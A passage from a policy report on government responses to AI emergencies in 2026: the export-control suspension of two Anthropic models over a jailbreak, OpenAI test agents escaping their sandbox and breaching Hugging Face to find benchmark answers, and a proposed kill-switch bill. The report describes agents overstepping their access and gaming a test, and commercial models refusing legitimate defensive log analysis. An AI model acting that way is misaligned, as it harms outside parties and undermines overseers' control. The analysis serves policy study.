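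The government's response looks slower if it is timed from April, when Anthropic released a first version of Mythos to selected partners. By June, officials had known for about two months what such a model could do. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of links to China. If this account is right, Amazon's warning set off a measure that part of the government already wanted.

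### How an "is informed" letter works

In 2022 the United States had restricted exports to Russia with a published rule that bound every exporter. Against Anthropic it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supplies the legal authority, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. The procedure has four steps:

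1. BIS decides that a certain kind of export carries a risk covered by its regulations.
2. It informs one company in writing that such exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs.
3. The company has to stop those exports or apply for a licence and wait for the answer.
4. If it continues without a licence, it faces civil and criminal penalties.

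Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters often came before a public rule, but the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick gave no reasons. The requirement applied "until further notice", so it had no sunset clause.

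The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licences, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through this review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not cover US citizens or permanent residents, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving them in the country.

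The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users and left its other models running.

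The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Whether remote use is an export

A hosted model runs on a server, so its users send prompts and receive replies but never receive a copy of the model. It is unsettled whether the company exports anything by giving them this access.

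*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is mostly unfavourable to the government. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The agency has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make access to the model one.

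Commerce could still rely on the possibility of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. But Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Under this argument, a complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out those answers.

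Access to a model's weights is a much clearer case. The weights are the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, and giving a foreign employee access to them probably is a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's staff than for its customers.

The letter's legal citations raised further doubts. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that comes with that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the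 legal framework at least plausible on its face. For ordinary customers, Bullock's view looks closer to the truth. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote use, and it would hardly have needed to if the law already covered such use.

A control written for AI models would have fit better. The Biden administration had created one for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that the government was not enforcing its earlier controls on models when it introduced new ones by letter.

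### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for the AI models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would use a classified set of tests to decide which models qualified.

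This order could not have removed Fable 5 from the market. Its framework would be voluntary and did not yet exist, because agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build it. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But that disclaimer covers only the one section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore use export law without breaching the order, even though the result looked much like the licensing that the President had just disclaimed.

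Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the episode showed the voluntary approach failing by its own standards. That is a little harsh, because nobody had built a voluntary framework, although something like it had taken place informally. Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

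By July, the government was backing the voluntary framework with a threat to restrict models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted the government's version on X, writing that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. Kessler later denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said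 the government had evaluated the risks itself. The AI Daily Brief, relaying Politico, mentions an NSA review of Amazon's findings, but the government did not publish one.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the vulnerabilities the model had identified as few, minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. After more than two weeks of further work, it reported that every model it had tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

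The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Anthropic's source says the call at 1 p.m. set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat, while an official says the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Both accounts could be partly true. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., but the letter came almost three hours later, after several calls in which Amodei asked for more time and information.

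The public evidence about the flaw favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was staking her own reputation on a technical judgement. SC Media reported that on 14 June security leaders headed by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. More than 100 experts signed their letter. They argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order's restrictions on defenders would not bind attackers.

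There was still a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and safeguards kept those abilities out of the public version. Officials might fear that a small hole in the safeguards meant there was a larger one. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's defence addresses only the concern about added risk. A government that worries about the capability itself may not want to wait for proof, because it cannot take back knowledge once it has spread.

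That reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than an 18-day pause. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and with each day the government had more time to check whether Amazon's finding pointed to one.

Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was fighting the label in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Later that month, before the general release of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI limited them to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. This suggests that officials' worries were not confined to Anthropic, although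 Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and received it after a general release.

### Congress and the courts

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) asked what the factual basis of the order was, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The members wanted a reply by 26 June. Their questions suggest that Congress knew little about the decision, which had ended hundreds of millions of people's access to a product.

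Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for lawyers, was the first to sue the government, on 23 June. It is an American firm based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

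Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote use is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter again. By contrast, Israel's Supreme Court set limits on the Shin Bet's phone tracking within a day of a challenge. The American order ended a week after Legion sued, which shows that a short measure can end before courts review it.

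### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Amodei and Trump attended the same meeting at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was no longer required to share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could vet its users. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later.

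To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. By Anthropic's figures, it stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The Commerce Department had issued its order over the old safeguards, but Anthropic says researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

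Anthropic also made broader commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and report them to the government.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

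Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this would have let both sides argue in more specific terms on 12 June.

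The US Commerce Department published no conditions for Fable 5's return. Anthropic's commitments are known mainly from its own announcement, and it is unclear which of them the government demanded. Italy's data-protection authority, by contrast, had published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, so outsiders could check what OpenAI did about each.

### What allies were told

Allied governments got no warning, whereas American officials had spent months negotiating with European governments before the Russia controls of 2022. European organisations with access through Project Glasswing lost it without notice or a date for its return, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to ask Washington for access to a product it had just arranged to get from Anthropic.

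Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away days later (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The 18-day order was part of a delay of about three months for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 only in September (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

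Britain's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of an evaluation. This was odd for a safety measure, since the institute was one of the few bodies able to judge independently how dangerous the models were. The British government asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, though they could have done so for three days at most. When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, every organisation on the approved list was American.

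Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). At the G7, French President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", Grenada Chronicle reported. The European Commission began assessing the effects on EU users and objected to discrimination against partners, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

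Many European politicians described the order as a kill switch aimed at them, but the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost the models too and the dispute was between Washington and one company. But losing a tool overnight does a hospital the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, and the order showed that the US government could cut off its allies' access to the models without consulting them.

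A single letter from the US government led to a worldwide shutdown without other governments agreeing to a common measure. Dozens of governments would have struggled to negotiate the same result. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that allies have no shared framework for controls of this kind, and that existing export-control groups are too slow because they decide by consensus.

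### One government, one firm and a hosted model

The suspension was fast because one official could sign the order, one company could carry it out, and the models ran on servers that the company could cut off. Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. It faced criminal penalties, had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and was already in court with the Pentagon. A firm that refused, or sued that night, might have kept its model online longer.

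The shutdown was also less disruptive than a later one could be. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing an established model would probably also take longer, because officials would have to hear from everyone who needed an exemption.

It is not known whether the order prevented any harm. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but nobody has published evidence, and Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion. The clearest security gain was the new classifier, which blocks behaviour that Anthropic considers routine defensive work. But for more than two weeks, defenders around the world went without a tool for repairing their software.

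Rasser proposes giving the government options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and a more serious one to restricted access. For an acute threat, a new agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. Seventy-two hours is longer than the 24 hours of June 2026, but most of the 18-day shutdown came after the order, while the two sides argued about facts that such a review could have examined at the start.

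No such procedure could have recalled Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

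## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the rules that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test. A month earlier, the US government had suspended two Anthropic models over what attackers might do with them. It did not order a shutdown after the July break-in, even though AI models had harmed an outside company. By early December, the United States had a bill in Congress, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and deadlines for that accord, but no binding law.

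### Early warnings and late disclosure

An agent is an AI model set up to carry out long tasks by itself with software tools. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents got round this restriction from 8 July, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to find them. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, but the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

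OpenAI had several earlier signs of the problem, and it concedes that some of them could have led it to respond sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents got onto the internet the next day.

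Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire attack. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July another alert, which at first seemed unrelated, led OpenAI to investigate its test systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and told it that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models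 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

### How OpenAI shut down its own model

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert. By 23 July it had shut down all known work on the prototype and related models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had missed. The shutdown took ten days from the alert, whereas Anthropic had taken two public models offline in less than five hours.

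The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its staff had to work out what had happened and preserve evidence while shutting things down. But a company controls a public product through a few known points of access, and it may be less sure where every version of a research model is running. An order to shut down a model can't take full effect until the company has found all the copies.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an emergency. A government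 order to shut down a leading model during a cyberattack could also take away a tool that the victims are using.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government order AI shutdowns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets two conditions:

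- It operates an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and every year after that. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

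The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. The sponsors also list throttling, or slowing a model down, as a duty, but the bill's text would only require CISA to consider mandating it, along with other partial measures such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

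The emergency power would work in four steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order. DHS then checks.
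4. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. In the first, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

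Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it.

The Commerce Department gave no reasons in its June letter to Anthropic. Under the bill, DHS would have to make a specific finding and report it to Congress, and the company would have a clear way to challenge the order in court. However, the bill sets no maximum length for a shutdown and no deadline for the report to Congress, so an order could last for months without a formal decision to renew it.

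### Whether the bill fits the cases that its sponsors cite

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the OpenAI incident and the June suspension, in which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". On a plain reading, the bill would probably not have applied to either.

The bill might not cover the OpenAI incident, because the incident began during a test and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could answer that the test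 ended for the agents once they left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI could also argue that its prototype had no customers.

The date of the draft probably explains the mismatch between the bill, which is about AI products in public use, and the incident, which an unreleased model caused. The pages of the bill on Lieu's website are stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The incident may have influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill and certainly brought it attention, but it cannot have shaped a text that already existed. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Moran had also introduced a bill on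 incident reporting in June.

The June case fits the bill's terms badly for other reasons. Through testing, Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which is not in itself one of the four kinds of covered incident. DHS could issue an order only after an incident, not on a warning alone. Fable 5 was also three days old and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If regulators applied the $500 million test to each model separately, every new model would escape the law in the year of its release. CISA could prevent this when it updates the definitions, or the courts could count a company's models together.

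The 15-day reporting rule would not have revealed the July incident any sooner. OpenAI disclosed it publicly two days after the alert of 19 July. If the 15 days had run from the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

Congress could fix most of these drafting faults by covering tests that affect outsiders and models that companies use only internally. Deciding whether DHS should be able to act before harm occurs would be harder, because that power would be both more useful and easier to abuse.

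### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters, including Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argue that nothing in current law guarantees that a company can switch off its own system. Steinhauser urged Congress to act before a crisis forces the decision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that reliable controls would help American companies sell AI for riskier uses, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, backed the bill but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

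Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. This is good evidence that the idea is popular, but voters can easily support an off switch when nobody is proposing to use it on a service they need.

The sponsors' better argument is about legal clarity, which the June suspension lacked. A law that specifies who decides, what they must find first, and how the decision can be appealed would be an improvement even if the government seldom used it.

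Critics worry about who would control the switch. In *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, Stan (2026) cites as a drawback that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. This concern has some force, given suspicions that a grudge motivated the June order. The list of covered incidents limits the government's discretion, but "loss of control" is a broad term, and the same department would make the finding, issue the order and hear the first appeal.

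TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt the operations of businesses that rely on a model. CISA would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules for companies. But the emergency section requires only that an order be proportionate, and it does not oblige DHS to consult the hospitals or banks that would lose the service.

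Foreign users would have even less say, since DHS would consult two other American officials but no allied government, although an order could affect customers around the world. POLITICO describes other governments as increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over AI models. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, a phrase already in the title of Lieu and Moran's draft of 13 July.

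### The bill's prospects

At the end of November the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again. That setback might not be serious, because House Democrats, who will have the majority in January, elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

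If the bill became law on 31 December, CISA's rules would be due by 31 March 2027, 253 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The power to order a shutdown does not appear to depend on those rules, so DHS might be able to use it earlier.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It grew out of a draft they published in June, so it too began before the incident. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in those areas. Lieu accepts a federal minimum but opposes a law that prevents states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but no revised bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

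Until Congress agrees on legislation, AI companies remain subject to state laws and general federal statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An executive order issued that day directed federal agencies to adopt the new term but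 did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company is to do:

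| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | say when its technical safety controls will be ready |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | if possible, have an independent committee of its board check that it is keeping to the accord |

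The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for having an auditor just by signing a contract. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

How much the accord owes to the July incident is uncertain. The best evidence of a connection is the wording published in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did. But Trump's order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework, so the administration was moving towards voluntary commitments before the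 incident. The incident may have influenced the content of the companies' promises more than their decision to make them.

Of the commitments, the internal team most directly addresses what went wrong at OpenAI. The company's monitoring tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' activity. A team with authority to stop a test could have acted on 27 June or 5 July. An outside auditor who checks procedures a few times a year would be less likely to catch a problem that developed over days, but might have noticed beforehand that nobody clearly had the authority to stop a test.

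### Time from the incident to each step

The table counts days from four possible triggers. The last column is the first deadline under the accord.

| Trigger in 2026 | Bill, 23 July | Accord, 29 September | First deadline, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces an alert to the test, 27 June | 26 | 94 | 187 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | 12 | 80 | 173 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | 7 | 75 | 168 |
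| OpenAI accepts responsibility, 21 July | 2 | 70 | 163 |

The government's response time can reasonably be measured from 16 July at the earliest, because by then Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement about an attack by an AI system. The 27 June alert is a fair starting point for judging OpenAI's response but not the government's, because officials had no known way of learning about it.

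The bill's two-day figure is the least informative in the table because the sponsors already had a text and two members of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone else's agreement. The accord took ten weeks from OpenAI's disclosure and needed every signatory company's consent. Time to order has no end point yet because no binding federal law had followed by 5 December, 137 days after the disclosure.

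After the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, the SEC approved a mandatory circuit breaker in 35 days. The SEC already regulated the exchanges and could approve rules for all of them, but no American agency had comparable authority over how AI companies test their models. The June suspension showed that the government could find a legal tool quickly when it wanted a public model withdrawn. In July, OpenAI was already shutting its prototype down, so officials had less reason to look for a legal tool.

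### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The timing does not prove that the Hugging Face break-in prompted this, but the break-in shows why such a channel could be useful. For four days after the first disclosure, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not who was running the system. If the victim had been a Chinese company, its government might have mistaken an American laboratory's accident for a deliberate attack. A quick message could have prevented that, but only if the laboratory had noticed the accident and told its own government.

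Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both sides saw a need for some joint guardrails, but he didn't explain what they would be. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Governments can reach a spoken understanding quickly, but each can later describe it differently, and officials are left without instructions on whom to call after an incident or how soon.

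## What made measures fast, and whether AI emergencies meet the same conditions

Governments took from a few hours to several months to adopt the measures in these cases. The times in the table run from the trigger that seems fairest for each case, and a different trigger would change many of them.

| Case | Trigger | Time to order | Time to effect | Time to coordination | Legal route | How it ended |
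|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX bans | second crash, March 2019 | 20 hours (China) | 28 hours (China) | 61 hours (EU only) | aviation regulators' orders | US lifted its ban after 20 months |
| Israel's phone tracking | first COVID-19 case, February 2020 | 23 or 24 days | 25 days | none | emergency regulations, later a statute | court restricted it after a year |
| Contact-tracing apps | China's alert, December 2019 | varied | launches after 80 to 268 days | about 42 weeks (EU) | mostly voluntary, with privacy rules | Australia closed its app in 2022 |
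| EU COVID certificate | first EU vaccine approval, December 2020 | 175 days | 192 days | 192 days | ordinary EU legislation | lapsed after two years |
| Export controls on Russia | invasion, February 2022 | same day (US) | weeks, for direct US exports | about 2 days (US and EU) | changes to existing export and sanctions law | no revocation recorded |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | the same invasion | 5 days | 6 days, for television | 6 days | sanctions regulation | still in force in July 2026 |
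| US single-share circuit breaker | flash crash, May 2010 | 35 days | about 6 weeks | none | exchange rules approved by the SEC | price bands replaced it |
| WannaCry | first infections, May 2017 | no order | 7 hours, by a private researcher | 221 days, for joint blame | none | worm shut itself down |
| SolarWinds directive | disclosure, December 2020 | same day | a day to disconnect, months to remove intruders | none | emergency directive | CISA closed it in January 2026 |
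| US order on PHP flaws | leak, October 2026 | 6 days | deadline after 9 days | none | standing directive | more fixes followed in November |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | data leak, March 2023 | 10 days | 12 days | none | data-protection order | service returned after four weeks |
| Indonesia's block on Grok | French complaint, January 2026 | 8 days | 8 days | none | online-content regulation | lifted after 22 days |
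| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's warning, June 2026 | about a day | under 5 hours after the order | none | private export-control letter | lifted after 18 days |
| US response to the OpenAI incident | disclosure, 16 July 2026 | none by 5 December (142 days) | none | none | bill and voluntary accord | still open |

Six conditions seem to explain much of the variation in speed. Most of the fast cases met several of them at once, so it is impossible to measure how much each contributed, and the table leaves out most crises in which governments did nothing. The cases are more useful for finding exceptions, such as governments that acted quickly when a condition was missing or did not act when it was met.

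### Legal powers already in force

Governments that issued orders within a day or two of the trigger used powers they already had. After the flash crash, US regulators had no rule for halting trading in a single share on every exchange, and took 35 days to approve one. But officials who had legal powers did not always use them quickly. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. South Korea had the best-prepared disease law of four governments but was the last to get its main tracing system running.

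The legal position on AI varies by country. In June 2026 the United States relied on an export law of disputed scope, and in July no American agency had clear authority over how OpenAI tested its models. The European Union gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists what the European Commission's AI Office can now do under the EU's AI Act:

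1. Demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91).
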